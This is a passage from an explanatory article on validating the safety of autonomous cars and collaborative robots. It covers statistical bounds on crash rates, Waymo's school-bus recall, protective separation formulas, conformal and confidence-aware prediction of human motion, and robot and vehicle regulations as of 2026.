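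### Deaths and the rule of three

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so a fleet has to drive much further before its record reveals anything about them. The rule of three gives a quick way to work out how far. Suppose an event has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials. The probability that it never happens is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest value of $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with no events, set this probability to 5%:

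$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true probability were higher, $n$ trials would pass without an event less than 5% of the time. By the same rule, 200 collision-free rounds in the doorway trial with a mobile robot could not rule out a collision rate of about one in 70.

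To show with 95% confidence that it causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, a fleet must drive about 300 million miles without a death. If one fatal crash occurs along the way, the fleet needs about 470 million miles in total.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, but the upper bound on its fatal crash rate is 6 per 100 million miles, above the rate of 2.2 for human drivers in the same areas. A fleet with the human rate would have had a one in three chance of driving that far without a fatal crash. Waymo accepts that it has not driven enough miles to test its effect on deaths, and it does not list deaths separately.

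The rule also applies to the zeros in Waymo's city figures. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none there. In Los Angeles, 67 million miles without one gives an upper bound of 0.04 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, the upper bound is 0.35 and the human rate is 0.22, so the cars' true rate could be higher than the human rate even though they have had no such crash.

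All these calculations assume that the risk per mile stays the same, but Waymo's totals combine many software releases. Waymo says that separating them by release would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that recent miles make up most of the total. That is a fair statistical point, but a fault in the newest release may have had little time to affect the figures.

### School buses

Waymo's school-bus recall shows how a new software release can introduce a fault that crash rates do not reveal. U.S. drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then drove past it while its signals were still on. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed that December, the cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release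 that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. This caused some cars to incorrectly calculate that they were blocking the school bus, so they drove on.

Waymo's recall covered 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 police citations and no collisions, and had installed new software on all the vehicles by 17 November. The new software prioritises staying stopped for the bus over keeping out of another vehicle's way. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, noted in an email to Waymo that officials in Austin had documented 19 incidents and had asked the company to stop driving while children travel to and from school.

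NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the incidents that followed, in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt.

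On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had solved the problem. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*. That claim is hard to interpret without knowing how many stopped school buses the cars have encountered since then.

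A change to the prediction software triggered the original fault, but the case is more about a traffic rule than about prediction. The car had to stay stopped, whatever it expected the bus or anyone else to do. The rule makes sense because children near a bus are hard to see and predict, and a driver who waits doesn't have to guess whether one will run into the road. Better average prediction accuracy would not make up for a planner that broke this rule.

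### Injuries from collaborative robots

No public record of injuries from collaborative robots seems to match Waymo's crash record. Investigators have described individual accidents, such as the forklift death in Washington State. US workplace injury records cover many more cases but, as Schoonover and colleagues noted, they lacked a standard code for robots, so a researcher would have to search written descriptions for words such as "robot". That search would miss robot accidents described only as involving a "machine", and it would include many accidents with fenced industrial robots that were not meant to work beside people.

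Even a complete count of injuries from robots would not give an injury rate without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven for vehicles. The number of robots is a poor measure because one robot may work beside somebody all day while another is alone except during cleaning. The best measure is the hours people spend within reach of a moving robot, but employers rarely have a reason to record them.

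Comparing injuries per worker can lead a safety manager to copy the wrong factory when workers spend different amounts of time near robots. In a hypothetical example, two factories each have two robot injuries in a year of 250 working days. In the first, ten people work beside robots for six hours a day, a total of 15,000 hours. In the second, 100 people each enter the robots' area for ten minutes a day, a total of about 4,200 hours. The second factory has one-tenth as many injuries per worker but 3.6 times as many per hour of exposure.

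A good comparison would also include the injuries people suffer doing the same job without a robot. A robot that occasionally bruises a hand but lifts all the heavy loads could still reduce injuries overall. Severity matters too, since one crushed arm is worse than many bruises.

By the rule of three, a factory that has gone a year without a robot injury can't rule out an average of three a year. A hundred similar factories that all went a year without one could together rule out an average of more than about one injury per factory every 33 years, but only if they counted injuries the same way and shared their records. Some of the missing hours may be easy to collect. Robots that use speed and separation monitoring, a safety function that slows or stops the robot before a person can reach it, already detect when somebody is near, so they could also log how long people spend nearby.

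## Mathematical guarantees against wrong predictions

Injury statistics become informative only after a machine has worked among people for a long time. A mathematical guarantee can apply from the first day because it is derived from assumptions about how people move and how the machine stops, and it holds for as long as those assumptions do. Engineers guard against wrong forecasts in three main ways: they plan for the fastest movement a person could make, keep a safety margin that would have covered most past errors, or widen the forecast when someone stops behaving as modelled.

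### Assuming the worst

For collaborative robots that use speed and separation monitoring, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 gives a formula for the smallest gap that still lets the robot stop in time, the protective separation distance:

$$S_p = v_h(T_r+T_s) + v_rT_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot, $v_r$ the robot's speed towards the person, $T_r$ the robot's reaction time, $T_s$ its stopping time and $S_s$ the distance it travels while braking. The margin $C$ allows for a hand that reaches into the sensing field before the sensor detects it, and the margins $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

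The formula doesn't predict what the person will do. A system that doesn't measure the person's speed has to assume that they are walking briskly straight at the robot, at 1.6 m/s. Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then brakes steadily to a stop in 0.3 seconds. The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m in that time. The robot travels 0.10 m before it brakes and 0.15 m while braking, since its average speed during braking is half its initial speed. The gap must therefore be at least 0.89 m before margins, and the person's assumed movement accounts for 72% of it.

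A robot that stops faster can work closer to people. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives a separation distance of 0.236 m, before sensor margins, for a UR10e arm that moves at 5 m/s, reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in 100. That looks too short, because it allows only 5 cm for braking. An arm that slows steadily from 5 m/s in 100 milliseconds travels 25 cm, which would make the total 0.44 m. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives about 0.8 m for the smaller UR3 arm at 0.5 m/s.

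A simple way to apply the rule is to divide the floor into zones. In *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), the robot runs at full speed while the person is in the green zone, slows down when they enter the yellow one and stops when they enter the red one. A finer method, which *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes, turns the current distance $S$ into a speed limit. Solving the formula for the robot's speed, with braking rate $a$ and all the margins in $C$, gives

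$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{v_h^2+(aT_r)^2+2a(S-C)}-aT_r-v_h.$$

The table applies this to the robot in the example, without margins.

| Distance to person | Speed limit if the person may approach at 1.6 m/s | Speed limit if the person approaches at 0.5 m/s at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 0.23 m/s | 0.70 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.52 m/s | 1.09 m/s |
| 0.89 m | 1.00 m/s | 1.68 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.63 m/s | 2.39 m/s |

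The difference between the columns is how much faster the robot could move with a reliable forecast. Measuring the person's present speed isn't enough to justify the speeds in the faster column, because someone moving slowly now can speed up during the 0.4 seconds the robot needs to stop.

ISO/TS 15066 also has a rule that permits contact, called power and force limiting. The arm may touch a person if the energy it transfers stays below a threshold for that part of the body. If $F_{\max}$ is the largest permissible force, $k$ the stiffness of the body part, and $m_r$ and $m_h$ the effective masses of the robot and the body part, the speed limit is

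$$v \le \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_r}+\frac{1}{m_h}}.$$

A light arm can therefore keep working slowly right beside someone. The rule offers little protection from an arm that holds a blade or a soldering iron.

### Reachable sets and fallback stops

A reachable set contains every position that a person or a robot could occupy by a certain time, given limits on how they can move. It is more precise than a single distance, which ignores the shape of the person and the direction of the robot's movement. If a hand can move at up to 2 m/s in any direction, its reachable set after 0.4 seconds is a ball with a radius of 0.8 m and a volume of about 2.1 m³. The volume grows with the cube of time, so a robot that stops in half the time has to avoid only an eighth of the space.

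*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) uses a safety program called SARA shield. At every control step, the program takes the next piece of the robot's intended movement and adds a braking movement that ends in a complete stop. It then computes the space the arm would sweep before stopping and the space each part of the person's body could reach. If the two don't overlap, the robot carries out the step. If they do, it continues on the last movement that passed the check, which also ends in a stop. The robot starts at rest and only takes steps that are followed by a verified stop, so it always has a safe way to halt.

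The proof assumes that the sensors detect the whole person, that the brakes work and that nobody moves faster than the limit. Someone running at 3 m/s would increase the 0.89 m distance in the example to 1.45 m. The sensors probably did not detect the worker in the forklift accident in Washington State.

Even when every assumption holds, a person can walk into a stationary robot. Stopping can also be the wrong response, so the fallback has to suit the machine and the place. A stopped arm may keep a trapped hand pinned, a stopped car can be hit from behind, and a drone that stops its motors falls.

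### Reasonable behaviour on the road

A car can't plan for everything that other road users are physically able to do. In the middle lane of a busy motorway, it has no movement available that would be safe if all the drivers around it swerved inwards. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which engineers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed in 2017, therefore requires a car to be safe only if others behave reasonably. It defines "reasonable" with numbers. A car following another in the same lane must keep a gap of at least

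$$d_{\min}=v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{+}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a_{+})^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}.$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car may accelerate at up to $a_{+}$ during its response time $\rho$ and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The front car brakes no harder than $b_{\max}$. If the result is negative, no gap is needed.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 mph, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and $a_{+}$, $b_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$ are 2, 4 and 8 m/s². The rear car must stay at least 21.7 m behind. If it had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, it would need 32.9 m, and other drivers would constantly pull into the space.

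No collision can occur if everyone follows these rules. However, somebody has to choose the limits they assume, and real drivers sometimes exceed them. A front car that runs into a lorry slows down far more sharply than 8 m/s², and the car behind may hit it despite having kept the required gap. A car that is guaranteed not to cause a crash can also still be in one, as Cruise's left-turn crash of 2022 shows.

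For pedestrians, the result depends heavily on the speed one assumes, as the earlier speed limits for passing a hidden adult or child show.

### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction uses recorded errors instead of an assumed limit. The engineer runs a trained predictor on recordings not used in its training, called the calibration set, and measures how far each forecast was from the person's actual position.

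Suppose there are 99 such errors. The next forecast will add a hundredth. If the 100 errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 past errors. That error becomes the radius of a circle around the new forecast, and the circle contains the person's actual position with a probability of at least 90%. With $k$ past errors and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, the engineer takes the error of rank

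$$p=\lceil (k+1)(1-\delta)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If $p$ is greater than $k$, there are too few recordings and the radius is infinite.

The method's strength is that it works with any predictor and makes no assumption about the shape of the errors. It uses a larger circle when the predictor is poor.

A planner needs circles for several moments at once. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses a union bound, the fact that the chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. If the total failure probability over 12 time steps is to be 10%, each step may fail with a probability of only 1 in 120. This requires at least 119 calibration trajectories ($k+1\ge 120$). With exactly 119, the radius at each step is the largest error recorded there, so one odd trajectory can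 inflate it. A total failure probability of 1% would take 1,199 trajectories. The planner then keeps the machine's path at least the required clearance plus the radius away from each forecast.

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses a less wasteful score. It divides the error at each step by a typical error for that step and keeps only the largest result for the whole trajectory. One radius, scaled by each step's typical error, then covers all the steps together. At a 90% target, nine trajectories are enough for a finite radius, but a radius based on so few would be erratic.

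The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the 90% is an average over all the calibration sets one might have collected. A particular set of 99 errors usually gives a true coverage between about 83% and 95%. The 90% is also an average over people. In the earlier example, where 95 pedestrians walk straight on and five turn into the road, circles that contain only the 95 have 95% coverage but miss everyone who enters the road.

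### When people react or the site changes

Exchangeability fails if the calibration recordings come from a quiet warehouse and the robot works in a busy one. It also fails if people respond to the robot. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the machine's actions do not change how people move, which they consider approximately true of a car that drives conservatively. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* that recordings of pedestrians who crossed in front of a slow car are a poor guide to what they do when the car accelerates. New circles change how the car drives, which changes how the pedestrians behave, and the circles are then out of date.

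Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, measured the effect in simulation. They calibrated the circles while the vehicles were driving without safety margins, then let the vehicles use the circles. The table shows results for three vehicles that reacted to each other. A miss means a vehicle's actual position was outside its circle, and the target miss rate was at most 10%.

| Calibration | Misses | Runs with a collision | Goal reached without collision |
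|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Repeated after each change in driving | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated, with the predictor retrained | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

With two vehicles, only one of which used circles, calibrating once had the opposite effect. The miss rate was 0.3% against a target of 15%, so the circles were far too large, and the vehicle sometimes got stuck. An engineer therefore can't correct for reactions by adding a little to every margin. Repeated calibration worked better, but without retraining, the circles began to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more than four rounds.

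Repeated calibration leaves a gap in each round, because the circles come from the previous way of driving. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues fill it with an extra margin. If $q$ is the radius that the latest recordings support and $r_{\text{old}}$ is the radius the car has been using, the new radius must satisfy

$$r_{\text{new}}\ge q+\kappa\,|r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}}|,$$

where $\kappa$ limits how far a person's path can shift for each metre of change in the radius. With an old radius of 2 m, new data that support 0.8 m and a $\kappa$ of 0.6, the car may reduce its radius to 1.25 m. It then collects more data and reduces the radius again.

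In their simulation of a car and a pedestrian, this method kept coverage at the 90% target and settled at a radius of about 0.78 m. Ordinary one-time calibration used a radius of about 0.54 m, and its coverage fell to nearly zero. The weak point is $\kappa$, which is valid only if a small change in the car's driving causes a small change in the person's path. A pedestrian at the kerb may wait for a car at one speed but cross in front of a slightly slower one, which changes their path by several metres.

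A robot can also simulate how people would react to its plans. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) does this for each plan, then recomputes the uncertainty circles around people's predicted positions and refines the plan. This avoids the long warm-up of adaptive methods, which adjust the circles as the robot observes prediction errors. But the reliability of the circles then depends on how closely the simulated people resemble real ones.

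Rahaman and colleagues address changes of setting that can be explained by a measurable factor, such as traffic density. A generative model learns which forecast errors go with each value of that factor, produces artificial errors for the current value, and adds a margin for its own inaccuracy. In a simulated two-lane corridor, the method kept its 90% coverage in ten different settings, including five that the model had not trained on. However, all ten varied along the same measured factor, and the method would not detect a change that leaves this factor unaffected. They also leave people's reactions to the car for future work. With 500 to 1,000 artificial errors, each planning step took up to half a second, in which a car at 30 mph travels 6.7 m.

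All three research groups that tested these corrections used simulations, so how well any of them works with real pedestrians is still unknown.

### Forecasts that widen when people surprise the model

A conformal circle keeps its size even if the person in front of the robot is plainly behaving oddly. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, make the forecast depend on how well the model has explained that person's last few steps. They model a walker at position $x$ as choosing each step $u$ with probability

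$$P(u\mid x)\propto e^{\beta Q(x,u)},$$

where $Q$ is higher for steps that lead more directly to the person's goal. If $\beta$ is large, the person almost always takes the best step, and the forecast is a narrow beam. If it is zero, every step is equally likely and the forecast spreads in all directions. Other researchers had treated $\beta$ as a measure of how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues treat it as confidence in the model and estimate it again after every step.

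Suppose the robot considers a high and a low value of $\beta$ equally likely. The person then steps sideways, which has a probability of 1% under the high value and 12% under the low one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the high value falls to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.12), or about 8%. After a second sidestep, it falls below 1%. The forecast widens within two observations, so the planner leaves more room. Older observations gradually lose weight, so confidence can recover.

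Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared the adaptive forecasts with forecasts whose confidence was always high or always low. When people walked straight to a goal the software knew, all three did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill the software didn't know about, the drone with adaptive forecasts kept further away from them and arrived sooner. When people headed for an unknown goal, that drone kept a similar distance but arrived several seconds sooner. The method assumes that people don't react to the drone, which was true in this test because the walks were recorded.

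The safety claim also depends on treating the collision risk at the riskiest moment of a path as the risk of the whole path. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is optimistic. The planner rejects any point on its path where the probability of a collision exceeds 1%, but ten moments at 1% each could add up to almost 10%. The method relies on constant replanning to correct the plan as the risk becomes clearer, which works only if the robot has enough time to react after the person's first unexpected step.

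*Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (2020), by Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, starts from the same premise, that people can always move in a way to which a model gave too little probability. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) relies on the model even less. It uses the probabilities only to sort actions into likely and unlikely ones, then computes everywhere the person could reach through likely actions. The exact probabilities can be wrong as long as the sorting is right. In one example, a person walked straight towards a goal that the model did not include. The ordinary forecast gave their path too little probability, but the sorted version still counted walking straight ahead as likely.

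Early versions were too slow for more than one or two people. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that follows 8,192 possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor and updates the forecast for one person about 125 times a second. With five people in a 9.6 m by 5.4 m room, it made 11 updates a second, and the robot averaged 0.7 m/s.

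In their trial, the wide forecasts around several people covered most of the free floor and made the robot too cautious, much like the freezing robot problem. Lu and colleagues fixed this by ruling out fast walking for anyone who was standing still, which frees up space but leaves out the case in which a standing person suddenly sets off. There were near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to people behaving differently from the model. People also often adjusted to the robot. When one of the two planners could not find a safe path, it kept following its previous one, which, unlike SARA shield's, was not guaranteed to end in a stop.

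### A robot that stops on the basis of a forecast

Thumm and colleagues combine conformal prediction with SARA shield's fallback stop. Two cameras film the person, and software estimates the positions of 13 joints and how uncertain each estimate is. A neural network uses two seconds of these positions to forecast the next 0.4 seconds. Conformal prediction then puts a ball around each joint at ten moments in the forecast, and SARA shield checks the robot's movement against these balls instead of the usual worst-case ones.

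A monitor looks for images and movements unlike those in the training data. When it rejects an image, the software fills in the missing pose from its previous forecast. A new forecast counts as valid only if the movement looks familiar and the last three images were all valid. On test recordings, 74.7% of the motion forecasts were valid, compared with 68.7% when all 50 images had to be valid. When a forecast is invalid, the robot uses what remains of an older one. Thumm and colleagues say that the conformal guarantee doesn't cover these reused forecasts.

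The network's average error 0.4 seconds ahead was 69.4 mm, compared with 57.3 to 59.2 mm for four established models. Thumm and colleagues think the error is higher because their network predicts 13 joints, while the published figures for the other models cover 22. The difference matters little for this purpose, since the size of the balls already reflects the error.

The table compares ways of drawing the balls. The last column gives an upper bound, at 99.999% confidence, on how many times per hour the robot would touch someone after the check had found its movement safe.

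| Method | Median volume | Forecasts with at least one miss | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, 2 m/s in any direction | 0.686 m³ | 0.29% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, separate for each joint and moment | 0.090 m³ | 1.30% | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, one threshold for the whole forecast | 0.413 m³ | 0.05% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| No calibration, errors assumed to follow a bell curve | 0.011 m³ | 18% | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

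Thumm and colleagues emphasise the separate balls, whose median volume is 7.6 times smaller than in the worst case. The corresponding radius is about half as large, 28 cm instead of 55 cm. The single threshold also looks attractive, because it had the fewest failures and its median volume was still smaller than in the worst case. But its largest balls were bigger, with one in twenty above 6.4 m³.

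The separate version only just meets its target of fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. That result depends on the simulated workplace, where the person was in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of each hour. If the risk grows in proportion to that time, five minutes per hour would roughly double it, and the version would miss its target.

A bigger concern is that the calibration data came from half of one person's recordings and the test data from one other person. The 99.999% confidence accounts for chance variation within those recordings but not for differences between workers. Thumm and colleagues also removed movements faster than 2 m/s from the test data, although a startled person may well move that fast. They describe the result as necessary but not sufficient for certification, partly because the system has no backup hardware.

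They also tried the system on a real Franka arm with a depth camera. In every instance they tested, the arm stopped before the person could reach it. They don't say how many instances there were, so the test shows that the system can run on a robot but not how often it would fail.

### Whether safety should rest on a forecast

Some argue that a forecast should never be used to reduce a robot's worst-case safety margins. Engineers can measure a robot's stopping time, but they can't test a forecast on everyone the robot will encounter. Forecasts are also least reliable in unusual situations, when people most need protection. Others reply that worst-case margins make shared work too slow. At 0.3 m from a person, the robot in the first example may move no faster than 0.23 m/s, which makes handing over an object tedious.

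Such margins added little time on Kim and colleagues' motor production line, but they would add more where a person and a robot arm work on the same part all day.

For robot arms, the two views can be reconciled. The robot can use a forecast to choose its next task and route, so that the arm is seldom where the person is about to be, while a separate distance check can always stop it. A wrong forecast then delays the work instead of causing an injury. The trial by Basei and colleagues suggests that this approach keeps much of the benefit of forecasting, since forecasts helped their arm get more done even though it always slowed down near people. Close work such as handovers can use the force limits. This arrangement seems the better choice until someone has tested a system like Thumm and colleagues' on many more people.

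Cars don't have that option, because anyone on the pavement within a car's stopping distance could step out. A car's safety has to rest on some assumption about what people will do, whether a learned probability or a fixed limit. A fixed limit is easier to inspect and to debate publicly, but it doesn't adjust for a school at drop-off time. A sensible compromise is to let the forecast make the car more cautious than the fixed limit requires, but never less. A wrong forecast could still cause needless braking, which injured people in the Zoox collisions, but it could not make the car keep less distance than the limit requires.

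## What validation in varied real settings would require

Whether a machine relies on a fixed limit or a learned forecast, somebody has to check that the limit or forecast matches how people behave. As of December 2026, no major standard or law sets a pass mark for predicting people's behaviour. The rules mostly govern how the machine behaves or require the manufacturer to argue that it is safe.

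| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Test of prediction |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 (industrial robots) | Current | None |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | None |
| ISO 21448 (vehicles) | Current, voluntary | Manufacturer sets its own |
| UL 4600 (vehicles) | Current, voluntary | Safety case must cover prediction, with no pass mark |
| EU approval of automated vehicles | In force since 2022 | Tests collisions, not forecasts |
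| UN rules on automated driving | Adopted June 2026 | None with numbers |
| US federal rules | Performance standard at an early stage | None |

### Rules for robots

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. One part, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the robot itself, and a second covers the finished application and the cell around it. The 2025 edition incorporates requirements for collaborative use from ISO/TS 15066, the specification with the protective-distance formula, according to The Robot Report and Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. ISO/TS 15066 is still in use. ISO (2025) describes it as a complement to the new standard, and ANSI's *Collaborative Industrial Robotic Package* contains all three texts.

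The rules on distance and contact force limit what a robot arm may do near a person, whatever that person does next, so they don't require predictions of the person's behaviour or tests of those predictions. A company that wanted to use predictions to shorten the protective distance would have to decide for itself what evidence would show that this was safe.

On 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will replace an older directive. An outside body will then have to assess any safety component that uses machine learning and has "self-evolving behaviour", according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. The certification company Intertek (2025) points out that the regulation doesn't define this term. The term might cover only models that keep learning in use, or also the far more common models that stay fixed after training.

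The answer matters for systems like the one Thumm and colleagues built, in which a trained network helps decide how close the arm may come to a person. On the narrow reading, such a network might be exempt from compulsory outside assessment even though it performs a safety function. If a network only chooses the robot's next task and a separate distance check stops the arm, the network would probably not count as a safety component on either reading.

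In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed how safety rules apply to machines containing AI. These machines would have had to meet both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. The European Commission must now write the AI Act's safety requirements into the Machinery Regulation instead, according to a memorandum on the Northern Ireland Assembly's website. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* reports that the matching technical standards aren't available yet. A robot maker planning for 2027 therefore can't know in detail what evidence its AI will need.

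### Rules for vehicles

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a wrong forecast from software working as designed. It requires manufacturers to look for situations that could cause such errors and to set their own validation targets. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, meaning a structured, evidence-backed argument that the product is acceptably safe. The safety case has to cover prediction, but the manufacturer chooses the measures and thresholds.

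A third standard, described in IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), sets out a minimum set of reasonable assumptions for a car to make about how other road users will behave. One example is whether a driver should expect a pedestrian on the pavement to jump into the road at any moment. Such assumptions make a planner easier to inspect, but only observation can show how often people in a particular city behave differently.

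The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles come closest to testing prediction. They require "anticipatory behaviour" towards other road users, but the tests measure collisions. A car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, an ordinary walking pace. If something hid the pedestrian, the car must reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h.

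The rules also cover people who enter the car's lane at short notice. The car must avoid hitting them if the time to collision at that moment is above a threshold, provided they were visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. The published thresholds match

$$\text{TTC}=\frac{v}{2\beta}+\rho+\frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $v$ is the car's speed relative to whoever is entering its lane, $\beta$ the car's braking rate (6 m/s²), $\rho$ the delay before braking starts (0.1 s) and $\tau$ the time the brakes take to reach full force (0.3 s). For a pedestrian who walks straight across, the relative speed is just the car's own speed, and at 50 km/h the threshold is 1.41 seconds. This is just enough time for a car that starts to brake once the person is already in its lane, so a car with fast brakes and no predictor at all could pass.

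On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as a shared method for validating such vehicles. The method relies on a safety case, a safety management system, several kinds of testing and incident reports after release. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft required that a car's driving "shall not cause a collision" but set no quantitative performance requirements. Most of the later edits listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) concerned numbering, fallback requirements and data recording.

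A regulator could still ask for evidence about prediction as part of the safety case. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group plans at least two rounds of amendments by January 2029, so more specific tests may follow. The FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

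The United States voted for the UN rules but does not have to adopt them, and Sidley thinks it almost certainly won't. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard yet covers how well an automated system drives. Work on such a standard began on 10 March 2026, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed programme for evaluating automated vehicles, in June. Bills for a federal framework were still before Congress at mid-year, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

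A future US standard will need an objective test that lets manufacturers check that their vehicles comply. This makes prediction hard to test, because a company can tune its model to any test it can run in advance. The regulator could publish the scoring method but keep the test sites secret.

### Describing the place and the people

A validation programme that filled these gaps would begin by describing the setting. For a robot workcell, the description would cover the tasks, tools, floor plan and everyone who comes within reach of the arm. Besides the operator, this includes cleaners, maintenance staff, visitors and temporary workers on the night shift, who may move in ways the operator never does. The forklift in Washington State killed a man who was clearing an obstruction, which was not part of the machine's normal cycle.

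Validating a car for a new city usually starts with its operational design domain. The EU rules list conditions that the car must recognise, including rain, fog, light, time of day, lane markings and type of road, but none that describe the people using the road. The UN draft also includes other road users and traffic context. But a proposal from WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, points out that the definition of the domain does not cover traffic behaviour, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Two cities could therefore match on every listed condition even if pedestrians wait for the signal in one and walk between moving cars in the other.

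Observers or roadside cameras could spend a few weeks recording how many people cross per hour, where and how fast they cross, and how many are children, older people or wheelchair users. The programme could use these counts to identify which groups it must test separately and to estimate how long it will take to encounter enough people in each.

The team should also decide whether safety will depend on the forecast. If the forecast alone keeps the machine from hitting someone, dangerous errors have to be extremely rare. If a separate distance check can always stop the robot, most wrong forecasts only cause delays, and the team needs much less evidence.

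### Sampling people and sites

Suppose a city requires that a car's predictor forecast a crossing too late for the car to stop less than once in 10,000 crossings. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 crossings with no such late forecast. One such forecast raises the number to about 47,000.

The requirement applies to each group or setting for which the city wants assurance. If 95% of 30,000 crossings involve adults walking unaided, only 1,500 involve anyone else. Even with no misses in those 1,500, the city can conclude only that the miss rate for everyone else is below about one in 500.

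These figures also treat every crossing as independent. In practice, a hedge that hides one pedestrian will hide the next one at the same corner, so 50 crossings there provide less information than 50 crossings at different corners. Statisticians allow for this with a design effect. If the team records $m$ encounters at each site, and the outcomes of two encounters at the same site have a correlation of $\rho$, the number needed is

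$$n=n_0\,[1+(m-1)\rho],$$

where $n_0$ is the number needed if all encounters were independent. With 50 encounters per site and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is $1+49\times0.1=5.9$, and 30,000 becomes 177,000.

| Encounters per site | Design effect | Encounters needed | Sites needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 57,000 | 5,700 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 177,000 | 3,540 |
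| 200 | 20.9 | 627,000 | 3,135 |

Recording 200 encounters per site instead of 50 reduces the number of sites needed by only 11% but takes three and a half times as many recordings in total, so it is usually better to record at more sites.

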